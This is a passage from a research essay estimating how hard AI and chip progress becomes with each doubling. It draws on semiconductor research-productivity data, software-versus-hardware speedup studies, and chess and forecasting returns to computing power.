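The Intel row is an extreme case. In 1971 Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the research in the sample, so the increase mostly reflects the rise of one firm within its industry. In the other rows, β ranges from 0.14 to 0.22, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because the estimate changed considerably before publication. Wit and Wisdom of an Engineer (2017), a blog, quotes the abstract of an early draft in which the number of researchers had grown "more than 75 times". That would mean effort grew about 10% a year and r was 3.5.

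Allowing for duplicated work changes the result less. Bloom and colleagues make this adjustment by setting λ to 0.75, and research productivity then falls 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. This lowers β to 0.15 and leaves r at about 5.

Chips are also an unusually favorable case. The same method gives a β of 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and 4.5 or 7.2 for corn, depending on which research is counted. Any value above 1 means that even the effort per unit is rising. Bloom and colleagues describe semiconductors as the field where returns diminish least, although one of their two series for cotton has a negative β. Research productivity still falls faster in chips than in the economy as a whole because chip research, funded by strong demand for better chips, expanded so quickly.

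### Brains of constant speed

Chip designers' brains work no faster today than they did in 1971, and Yudkowsky built an argument on this fact in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). Moore's law relates computing power to calendar time, but he thinks computing power fundamentally depends on how long researchers spend thinking and experimenting. As long as humans do the research, the record fits both versions equally well, because a year on the calendar is also a year of thought. The two versions predict different growth if the researchers are programs running on the chips they design.

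In that case, the first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after takes 4.5. The doublings take 36 months in total, after which computing power is infinite. If the researchers speed up continuously instead of in steps, the total is 26 months. This is Box 4 without the outside effort (dI/dt = I²), and it also assumes that a research staff of fixed size and speed doubles computing power at regular intervals. Yudkowsky calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and uses it only to illustrate how strong feedback changes a growth curve.

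Yudkowsky later defended the idea by recounting an exchange with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He had asked Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil suggested, on the spot, that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky replied that human engineers did improve chips exponentially, which they could not have done if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent an explosion.

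As it stands, this answer works only if the number of engineers was constant, because a staff that grows fast enough can keep progress exponential even if the work gets much harder. But the data on research effort make that assumption unnecessary. Suppose that machine researchers' effort rises in step with chip performance. Progress then continues at an unchanged exponential rate, as on Kurzweil's chart, only if β is 1. But if β were 1, the human industry would have had to expand its research as fast as density, by a factor of three million, to sustain Moore's law, and it expanded its research by a factor of only 18.

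Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore still holds after the correction for chips, though his premise doesn't. If β is 0.2 instead of zero, the singularity in his continuous scenario comes after about 32 months instead of 26. He knew that staff numbers had grown far less than transistor counts, and he credits the researcher Carl Shulman with observing that Intel "does not employ 343 million people".

Making researchers faster may also help more than adding researchers. Yudkowsky says that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. If so, the 18-fold increase in staff helped less than an 18-fold increase in speed would have, and the difficulty exponent for faster minds is below 0.2.

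Some of the feedback in his scenario already exists, since engineers design chips on computers. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's staff had to use machines from ten years earlier, the next doubling might take 19 months instead of 18. A commenter strongly disagreed, writing that modern processors are so complex that designers must simulate them before production, and that 1998 hardware could not have simulated the chips of 2008. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and spend somewhat more on computers, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Neither worked at Intel or offered data.

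If the commenter is right, the 18-fold figure for growth in effort is too low. Bloom and colleagues convert spending on computers into researchers at the same rate as spending on salaries, although a dollar of computing bought far more simulation in 2014 than in 1971. Counting the simulations would raise β.

The scenario is weaker on the physical side of the work because it assumes that robots and instruments speed up along with thought. Yudkowsky himself notes that sensors and manipulators have improved more slowly than computing. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much in an intelligence explosion. He thought better algorithms would matter more, and that an AI would rather spread onto existing machines than wait for new chip factories.

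### Disputes over the semiconductor estimate

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the research, argues that the result is unsurprising. It accepts that chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, and that a further doubling needed 25 times as many researchers as the first. But it argues that the latest doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did, so there is no reason to expect it to take the same number of people. This is correct in terms of Bostrom's equation, and it is why recalcitrance fell. Bloom and colleagues don't really disagree, and admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", which is still the right question to ask about Box 4.

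Another objection is that density does not measure useful performance. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used computing per watt or the cost of information technology instead, and that designers have shifted from speed toward saving energy. With effort growing 6.8% a year, recalcitrance falls on any measure of performance that doubles in less than about ten years. Price-performance easily meets this condition. It has often grown faster than density, so it would also give a somewhat lower β, though the series cover different periods. Serial speed has not met the condition since 2004, so chips became much harder to improve for anyone whose programs cannot run in parallel.

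Density has also become a less complete measure of what limits an AI system. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which assembles processors and memory into one unit, rather than the logic chips. Epoch's price-performance series doesn't fully solve this problem, because it uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs often run well below those speeds while they wait for data.

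Research spending is also hard to attribute. A firm's share of patents in the semiconductor class only roughly indicates how much of its research budget went into denser chips. The budgets cover only companies, so they leave out university and government laboratories. Research in other fields may also improve chips. Bloom and colleagues argue that a discovery borrowed from materials science would make chip research look more productive, so it cannot explain the decline they found. Bostrom, however, counts the rest of the world's contribution as part of optimization power. If the outside research that matters to chips grew faster than the industry's own, total effort rose more than 18-fold.

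Effort per doubling was constant only if such errors led the researchers to underestimate the effort of 1971 by a factor of 18 relative to 2014. Recalcitrance rose only if they missed a further 165,000-fold increase in effort. The first error would be remarkable, since the researchers sought out forgotten firms for their sample, and the second is not credible.

Fort and colleagues (2025) raise a different challenge, about the step from ideas to economic growth, in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had increased, that the link between patents and growth was fairly stable, and that the decline was in output unrelated to patenting. Asterisk makes the related suggestion that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

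This is a serious problem for estimates that infer ideas from sales or GDP, including some in the same paper by Bloom and colleagues. It matters much less for the semiconductor estimate, where output is a physical property of the chip and can be measured without market data. Patents are also a doubtful substitute for density. If the average patent contains a smaller advance than before, researchers can file more patents each year even as each doubling of density becomes harder.

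Research productivity can also decline more steeply without the technology becoming harder to improve. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be spending more on research that protects their market position, and that less basic research may have hurt productivity generally. Yudkowsky suggested that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the schedule the industry expected from Moore's law. Progress could then look steady on the chart even if the difficulty changed irregularly, and an average β over 43 years would be a poor guide to the next doubling.

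### The cost of factories

Research budgets leave out most of the money spent on building factories. Bostrom's endnote mentions the rising investment in chip plants, and Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, remarks that each doubling of density has become more expensive and more difficult. According to Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a new plant doubles about every four years.

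It is debatable whether the cost of building chip factories belongs in recalcitrance, because Bostrom defines optimization power as design effort, and building a factory is not design. But a new manufacturing process is useless until someone builds a plant for it, so predictions of the pace of improvement have to include that cost.

In the extreme case where plant construction was the only effort and followed Rock's law, effort would grow at about 17% a year, r would be 2 and β would be 0.5. Recalcitrance would still fall, but only as the inverse square root of density. Rock's law describes costs in current dollars, so correcting for wages would lower the growth rate, while an increase in the number of plants would raise it.

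Factories affect the timetable more than they affect the exponent. A machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person still has to wait for the factory to be built, the equipment to arrive and the test batches to run. We can't tell from the historical record how much of this delay better planning could remove, because human engineers were never fast enough for construction to hold them up this much.

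### From transistors to intelligence

The semiconductor series ends in 2014, before AI chips were a large business, so it cannot be combined with Epoch's prices to calculate r for the years since. It also covers only chips, leaving software developers out of the research effort and their improvements out of the output.

A more basic limitation is that doubling a chip's transistors does not double its intelligence. If intelligence rises as density to the power k, the difficulty exponent for intelligence is 0.2/k. With k at 0.2, intelligence doubles only when density grows 32-fold, and each unit of intelligence takes the same research effort as the last. If k is below 0.2, the recalcitrance of machine intelligence rose over these fifty years, even though transistors became much easier to add.

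## Tests that separate software gains from hardware gains

Bostrom's supposition relies on better software as well as better chips. Researchers have measured software's contribution by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. For neural networks, they have measured how much less computation a modern system needs to match an old result.

### Splitting a speed-up in two

Suppose that a scheduling problem took 1,000 seconds with the best program and an ordinary computer of 2001, and takes one second today. To find out how much of the gain comes from hardware, run the old program on the new computer. If it takes 50 seconds, the new computer runs the old program 20 times as fast. The new program must then be 50 times as fast as the old one on the same computer:

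Total speed-up = hardware factor × software factor

1,000 = 20 × 50

These factors are averages for mixed integer linear programs, taken from *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022). A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of something, such as the lowest cost of running a factory, within limits that are all linear equations or inequalities. In a mixed integer program, some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as a number of trucks, which usually makes the problem much harder. For ordinary linear programs, the hardware factor was again about 20 and the software factor about 9, for a combined factor of about 180.

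Since the hardware and software factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is to count doublings. The hardware factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings. The software factors are 50 for integer programs, or 5.6 doublings, and 9 for linear programs, or 3.2 doublings. Software therefore supplied 57% of the doublings for integer programs and 42% for linear ones.

To isolate the effect of hardware, Koch's group ran the same 2000 version of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7. On 33 linear programs the i7 was 21 times as fast on average, but the speedup varied by program, from 16 to nearly 47 times. A different test, on network flow problems, gave an average speedup of 20 times, which fell by half when the i7's other cores were busy.

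The split can also depend on the order of the comparison. In the example above, the new program should take 20 seconds on the old computer. If it took 100 seconds, the same thousandfold gain would look like a hardware factor of 100 and a software factor of 10. This happens when the new program relies on something the old computer lacks, such as several cores or a large memory. Part of the gain then requires both the new program and the new machine, so no test can assign it to just one of them.

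Koch's results include some of this joint gain. The new solvers could use up to eight cores, while most of the old ones could use only one. Programs written for 32-bit machines also get no benefit from the larger memories of 64-bit machines.

### Solvers, games and simulations

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records on logic solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring, optimization and machine learning. Where the records did not separate software from hardware, she estimated the hardware contribution and subtracted it from the total. She concluded that software gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. Koch's results are close to this when measured in doublings, with software gains equal to 73% of hardware gains for linear programs and 131% for integer programs.

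Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs had gained about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Grace attributed about half of the progress in both games to hardware, though her estimates for chess were very noisy. The largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades while computing power rose ten-thousandfold, and she could not tell how much of that progress came from hardware. Percentage accuracy in machine learning had improved more and more slowly, but she pointed out that an extra percentage point may be worth much more to a translation program at 90% accuracy than at 30%.

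The choice of problems strongly affects such estimates. In competitions for logic solvers, speed improved by only 5 to 15% a year. Surveys that chose their problems afterwards found much faster progress. Grace reports that some integer programming solvers roughly doubled in speed every year when tested on modern problems. Over two decades, that would be about a millionfold gain, compared with Koch's figure of 50-fold.

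Much of this gap probably comes from the problems that old programs cannot finish. People collect modern problems partly because earlier solvers struggled with them, but running times can be compared only on problems that both programs can solve. Koch and colleagues found 149 problems in a standard 2017 collection that none of their old solvers could finish within 24 hours, even on the new computer. No solver could handle one enormous linear program when it was published in 2008. A year later a solver finished it in 139 days, and a modern one on a larger machine takes 16.5 hours. Koch's group therefore thinks its averages considerably understate software progress. The group also acknowledges an opposite bias, because developers have tuned recent solvers on the same standard problems.

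The earlier studies that Koch's group reviews suggest that progress in these solvers slowed. One found a thousandfold software gain for linear programs between 1987 and 2001, a doubling about every 17 months. The ninefold gain over the next two decades is a doubling about every six years. For integer programs, CPLEX became about 12 times as fast between 1997 and 2002 but only 4.7 times as fast over the following ten years. These studies used different problems and time limits, so the exact rates aren't comparable, but the slowdown for linear programs is too large to dismiss.

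Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old and new SAT solvers on old and new hardware. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 and 2019 on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 Xeon server, using 200 problems with a limit of 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each. All runs used modern operating systems and compilers, so the test doesn't measure progress in those.

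| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, at least one succeeds | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, at least one succeeds | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better on average than old software on the new computer. The two combinations tied at 124 problems when a problem counted as solved if any of the three solvers solved it. Fichte and colleagues conclude that software mattered at least as much as hardware.

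The results for individual solvers show that a simple split between software and hardware gains can fail badly. On the 1999 computer, MapleSat19, which won the 2019 solver competition, solved 77 problems, and Grasp, from 1996, solved 73. On the 2019 computer, they solved 195 and 76. So 23 years of better software added four problems on the old computer and 119 on the new one. Fichte's team has no firm explanation, but suspects that MapleSat19's developers tuned it heavily to modern hardware. Glucose, another new solver, solved 106 problems on the old computer.

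Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears in plain solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote without hardware-specific tricks. One uses the standard method of the early 1990s, and the other uses its successor, which remembers the combinations that led to dead ends. The older method solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware improvement did not help it. The newer method solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. Adding a step that first simplifies the formula did not help the older method on the old computer, but it raised that method's count on the new one from 4 to 45.

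### The rate of progress in neural networks

Researchers usually measure the algorithmic efficiency of neural networks by counting the arithmetic operations used in training, so chip speed does not affect the comparison.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked how much computation was needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, the amount had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Chips that double in density every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years.

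"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" argues that its estimate of a 44-fold gain may be far too low for progress in image recognition, because the count starts when AlexNet already works. The methods of a decade earlier might have needed an enormous amount of computation to reach the same accuracy, if they could reach it at all. Any test with a fixed target measures how much less computation an existing ability needs over time and leaves out the work that first made the ability possible.

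In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the published results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, without retraining any of them. They estimated how much computation each year's methods would have needed to predict text with the same accuracy. The requirement halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). The total gain was roughly 22,000-fold.

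*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares this with several other estimates. A study of image recognition found a halving time of 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Another study, of inference rather than training, used the prices of openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it found a gain of 3.2 times a year.

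Two estimates from late 2025 are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues, put software progress at a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year for catch-up progress, the fall in the computation needed to match an earlier model's capability.

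| Estimate | What is held fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× |
| Image recognition, from 2012 | Accuracy at classifying images | 2.5× (1.4–8) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Accuracy at predicting text | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) |
| Inference prices without hardware, 2024–2025 | Score on science questions | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| *Rosetta Stone* | Level on a combined index of tests | 6× (1–50) |
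| Catch-up estimate | A level that a model has already reached | 16–60× |

The differences look enormous partly because annual factors compound. If software gains multiply training efficiency by 2.7 each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $5 million in three years. At a factor of 60 a year, it would cost less than $500.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts as software. A model's accuracy at predicting text depends mainly on its first and largest stage of training. Scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge also improve with later training and better-chosen data, so they can rise faster. A developer who is catching up may have a further advantage, because training a small model on a larger model's answers can lower the developer's costs, but that saving depends on what someone else spent to train the larger model.

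Prices reflect even more causes. Tadepalli reports that the raw price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. Developers also use extra computation in training so that a smaller model can do the same job. Roughly 10 to 100 times as much training computation makes a model about ten times cheaper to run. This saves money on a popular product, but it shifts computation from running the model to training it, so it is not a pure gain in efficiency.

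The *Rosetta Stone* index can also be split into software and hardware contributions, as a solver's speed can. Software contributed 0.30 units of progress a year and computing power 0.27, so software's share was about 52%. That is close to Grace's 2013 result, but here the hardware contribution includes higher spending as well as better chips. The computing power behind the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year, mainly because developers spent more money on it. Performance per dollar grew only 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's figures, so software contributed much more than better chips alone.

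Language models have improved faster than Bostrom's 18-month doubling time implies, and solvers have improved more slowly. For language models, if software efficiency doubles every 8.4 months and hardware price-performance every 21, effective compute per dollar doubles every 6 months. For solvers, Koch's total speedups of 180 and 1,000 times over two decades correspond to doubling times of about 32 and 24 months.

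### Gains that grow with the computing budget

Giving an annual rate for software means assuming that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every model size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while looking for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain in language models.

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace one component of a modern system with its older equivalent and measure how much more computation the system then needs. One set of these experiments used a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. Normalizing the signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it made the largest difference, reducing the computation needed by a factor of 1.87. The modern optimizer, which adjusts the network during training,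 reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with an older one. A better way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%.

These savings also overlap. The group compared its modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. Multiplying the individual savings predicted a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. A part designed for one system may work especially badly in another, so swapping parts one by one exaggerates what each contributed.

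The group did not test three other innovations. Published estimates credit networks that activate only some of their parts for each word with a factor of about 2, better training data with about 3, and better ways of cutting text into pieces with about 1.6. Multiplying by these factors brings the total to 76, about 290 times too small to explain the factor of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results at each computing budget:

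L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the number of operations spent on training, and 1.9 is the estimated minimum error for any model. The exponent α determines how fast extra computation reduces the error above that minimum. It was 0.093 for modern Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Removing most of the Transformer's newer components lowered α only slightly, to 0.089.

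Because the slopes differ, the Transformer's advantage grows with the compute budget. At equal error, it is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's budget, so each tenfold increase in that budget nearly doubles the advantage. It was a factor of 7.9 at a remaining error of 3.4 and 29 at 2.5. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2017, it is about 77.

A similar effect comes from a change in how developers divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. A widely used rule from 2020, by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, put most of any increase into the model. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increased model size and training data about equally. The two rules give similar results in the range Kaplan's group tested, but the older one wastes more and more computation as budgets grow beyond it. Gundlach's group calculated the gain from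 switching rules using published formulas. It is unclear how many developers followed either rule.

Extending everything to a typical large budget of 2023 gives these factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Better division between model and data | 3.7 |
| Innovations that help equally at any scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of the total, counted in doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Data selection or many small innovations might account for the difference, but the earlier estimate may also be too high. Gundlach's group cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that statistical estimates of this kind could overstate progress by about a factor of ten.

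The experiments directly show that the two curves have different slopes, but the factor of 352 is an extrapolation. The largest Transformers in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, and the 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10^22, about 65,000 times as much. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860, even when the curve has to pass through a measured point. The gap could be wrong if the LSTMs were poorly tuned, since researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers and have hardly tried with large LSTMs. The results also stop in 2023, before most of the progress in training models to reason at length.

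Ho and colleagues had considered scale-dependent progress but left it out of their main model. When they allowed the exponents to improve over time, the estimated change was very small, and a version with only this kind of progress predicted results about as well as one with no progress. This is evidence against Gundlach's conclusion, but it isn't strong. A model in which exponents change slightly each year may miss a single jump from one kind of network to another. Computing budgets also rose steadily over the period, so a gain that grows with computation is hard to distinguish from one that grows with time.

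The rate of progress then depends on the baseline. Some recent Transformers activate only some of their parts for each word. If a series of these is trained, each on a larger budget than the last, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. A company that bought more chips every year could therefore truthfully report either 63% annual growth or none, without having invented anything.

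### Software progress on fixed hardware

Some apparent software progress therefore needed more hardware, just as MapleSat19 needed a modern computer. Gundlach's group estimates that a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency by a factor of only 20 for someone limited to 10^16 operations per training run. Moore's law would give a factor of 32 over the same period. A factor of 20 in ten years is a doubling every 28 months, compared with every 8.4 months in the general trend. The same worldwide research effort produced both results, so each doubling of efficiency at that small scale took more than three times as much effort as the trend suggests.

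If an AI improves its own software faster than anyone can build chips, and the hardware stays fixed, the part of the trend that came from growing budgets stops. Software recalcitrance is then higher than the historical rate implies. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms increase capability until A reaches T, after which they add nothing until the laboratory gets more computing power.

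A shortage of computing power could also make good ideas harder to recognize. A method that helps only in large models may look mediocre or even harmful in a small test, and researchers who can't run a large one will probably drop it.

Tadepalli includes one estimate that counts only the innovations that help equally at any scale. They amount to a factor of 2.6 over 2012–2023, or about 9% a year. That is too pessimistic a forecast of progress on fixed hardware, because innovations that help more at larger scales can also help at a fixed scale. The Transformer was worth a factor of about 77 at 2017 budgets. A laboratory with a fixed budget of that size would have gained all of it by switching, and would have missed only the later growth of that advantage. A laboratory that stopped buying chips today could still benefit from a new design, and it would have far more computing power than anyone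 had in 2017. Tadepalli gives the 9% figure a weight of only one sixth in his overall average of about 2.5 times a year.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that growing budgets may have caused the bias toward large scale. Developers who expect ten times as much computing power in two years have good reason to look for methods that work well at that size. With fixed hardware, they would look for methods that work at their current scale, and might find more of them than the record suggests. Nobody has tested this, so the historical share of scale-dependent gains is a poor guide to what researchers could achieve if budgets stopped growing.

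None of these tests measures the effort behind the progress. Grace wanted to relate the two, but found effort much harder to measure than speed. Even when a chess program has a single author, it is hard to know how many hours he spends on it or how many of his ideas came from other programmers. Without a figure for effort, the rate of progress does not determine recalcitrance. The slowdown in linear programming after 2001 could mean that solvers became harder to improve, or only that fewer people were working on them.

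## What more computing power has bought in performance

Efficiency estimates measure how much less computation is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. One can also measure how performance changes as computation grows. This second approach gives the strongest case for rising recalcitrance, because in many fields each doubling of computing power has improved performance only about as much as the doubling before, and sometimes less.

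### Chess ratings and search depth

Chess programs have played rated games for decades, so their record is unusually long. Under the Elo system, a player's expected score depends only on D, the player's lead in rating over the opponent:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction.

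A chess program chooses its move by looking ahead a number of plies, where one ply is a single move by one side. In 1982 the developer of Belle, then the computer chess champion, played copies of the program against each other at different search depths. Between 3 and 8 plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points, with no sign of a decline. A longer series of matches the next year gave 217 points per ply. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz 2000) reports that four other programs later gained between 195 and 232 points per ply.

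Each additional ply multiplies the number of positions a program must examine. With ten possible moves at every turn, four plies mean 10,000 positions and six mean a million. A program that improves steadily with depth therefore improves only with the logarithm of its computing power. If each ply multiplies the work by 5.5, Belle's gain of 246 points per ply comes to about 100 points per doubling of computing power. Other experimenters varied thinking time or speed directly, and measured 156 points per doubling for a program called TechMate and 109 for one called Zugzwang.

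Heinz doubts the early figures because most of the matches had only 16 to 80 games. At 95% confidence, a score of 75% in 20 games is compatible with a true score from 56% to 94%, or a rating lead of about 40 to 480 points. He estimates that detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match.

He then played 14,650 games between copies of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, with one copy searching one ply deeper than the other. The gain from the extra ply peaked at 169 rating points for 7 plies against 6, then fell at every step to 84 points for 12 against 11. The deeper copy's loss rate stayed at about one game in ten, but its share of wins fell from 56% to 36% as more games ended in draws. Haworth later rechecked the statistics and found the evidence somewhat stronger than Heinz had claimed.

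Newer programs show the same decline over a wider range. In *Doubling of time control*, the forum member fastgm played Komodo 9.3 against itself from 1,500 opening positions, with 3,000 games in each match. In another member's table of the resulting ratings, the first doubling of speed added 144 points and the eighth added 51. Stockfish gains 2.10 points from a 1% increase in speed in very fast games but only 1.43 in games six times as long, according to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023).

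Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a neural network for 2.5 days on eight graphics processors, entirely on games against itself, and tested it against Stockfish 13 with limited search. The network played at a rating of 1,658 without searching and 2,456 with 100 searches per move. The next three tenfold increases in searches added 469, 189 and 137 points. The two largest searches explored several lines of play in parallel, which saves time but weakens each choice slightly, so the gains may actually shrink a little more slowly than these figures suggest.

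| Test | Elo gain at the shallow end | Elo gain at the deep end |
|---|---|---|
| Fritz 6, one extra ply | 159 (6 plies against 5) | 84 (12 against 11) |
| Komodo 9.3, one doubling of speed | 144 (first doubling) | 51 (eighth) |
| Braun's network, one doubling of search | 141 (100 to 1,000 searches) | 41 (10,000 to 100,000) |

Part of the decline occurs because no chess program can improve on perfect play. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, in which case two strong programs will draw more often as both approach it. The rating gap between them then shrinks even if the program that searches deeper still finds better moves. Scientific research has no comparable ceiling in sight, so the flattening at the top level of chess is weaker evidence about AI in general than the logarithmic gains at lower levels.

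### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

These experiments change the computing power of a single program. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared different systems over several decades instead, and did so in five fields. They gathered records of how well each system performed and how much computing power it used, then fitted a straight line:

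Performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The slope b is the improvement that goes with a tenfold increase in computing power. They took R², the fraction of the variation in performance that the line accounts for, as the share of improvement that computing power explains.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in computing | Growth in computing per year | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 88% |
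| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.30 to 0.36°F less error | 51% | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 87% |
| BP's offshore drilling | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 70% | 85% |

The chess data run from a program on an IBM mainframe in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. The slope is equivalent to 73 points per doubling, close to the 60 or so that the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had assumed when they planned its hardware. (One passage of the paper puts the total growth in chess computing at only 140-fold. That can't be right if it grew 38% a year for six decades, and another passage gives a factor of 100 million.)

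Go is the field where computing power explains least. Records of early Go programs are poor, so the analysis starts in 1990, and the researchers had to infer many ratings from the handicap stones that programs received against people. Monte Carlo tree search, a new search method, transformed Go programs in 2006. Hardware use also grew enormously. By the researchers' rough count, AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power to beat the champion Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov.

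The average error in three-day temperature forecasts from NOAA, the American weather agency, fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation, even if the model treats the physics inside each block the same way. At a third of a degree per tenfold increase in computing power, halving the 3.0°F error would take roughly 30,000 times as much computing power. This linear trend can't continue forever, because it would eventually put the error below zero.

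For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues looked at about 200 papers from a regular prediction contest but could find the computing power used for only five systems. They had to estimate the figure for one of these, the first AlphaFold, as four times the computation of another program. The 87% therefore rests on five data points and is little help in judging how much of the later AlphaFold's success came from its new design.

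The drilling result is also fragile. The researchers meant to study four oil companies, but two had too little data and a third's records looked unreliable, which left only BP. They studied offshore exploratory wells, where companies depend most on computer models of the rock, and first adjusted for an assumed fall in the success rate of 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 points per tenfold increase, this would add about 230 points to the success rate, which is possible only because the assumed decline offsets it. When computing power and drilling difficulty both rise steadily, it is hard to separate their effects with a regression.

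Thompson and colleagues use evidence other than the regressions to argue that computing power caused the improvements. They note that engineers in these fields test this directly. Before asking for a larger computer, for example, NOAA can let a forecast that must normally finish in an hour run for two and see whether it improves. They add that organizations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such machines, which would make little sense if the machines didn't help. Both arguments are persuasive evidence that computing power matters, but neither supports the exact shares.

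The shares are probably too high as estimates of what hardware alone contributed. Programs improved while computers did, and a line fitted to computing power alone attributes the gains from both to computing power. The researchers add in their conclusion that the effect of computing power includes the changes in algorithms needed to exploit it. They also cite a test in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary home computer of 1994, whereas Deep Blue needed 480 specialized processors a few years later. Grace's earlier estimate that hardware supplied about half of the progress in chess fits that test better than 88% does.

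Software may also explain why the gain per doubling has stayed roughly constant historically while shrinking for individual programs. Komodo's gain per doubling fell by almost two thirds over eight doublings, but the gain across six decades of programs stayed near 73 points per doubling, presumably because programmers kept finding better uses for additional speed.

### The research behind each point

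The paper mainly finds that linear improvement in performance took exponential growth in computing power. The chip record links computing power to research effort, since each doubling of chip density took about 15% more research than the one before. If each doubling also added the same 73 Elo points, recalcitrance rose on this scale, because the chip research needed to gain one Elo point grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, in step with the industry's total research effort.

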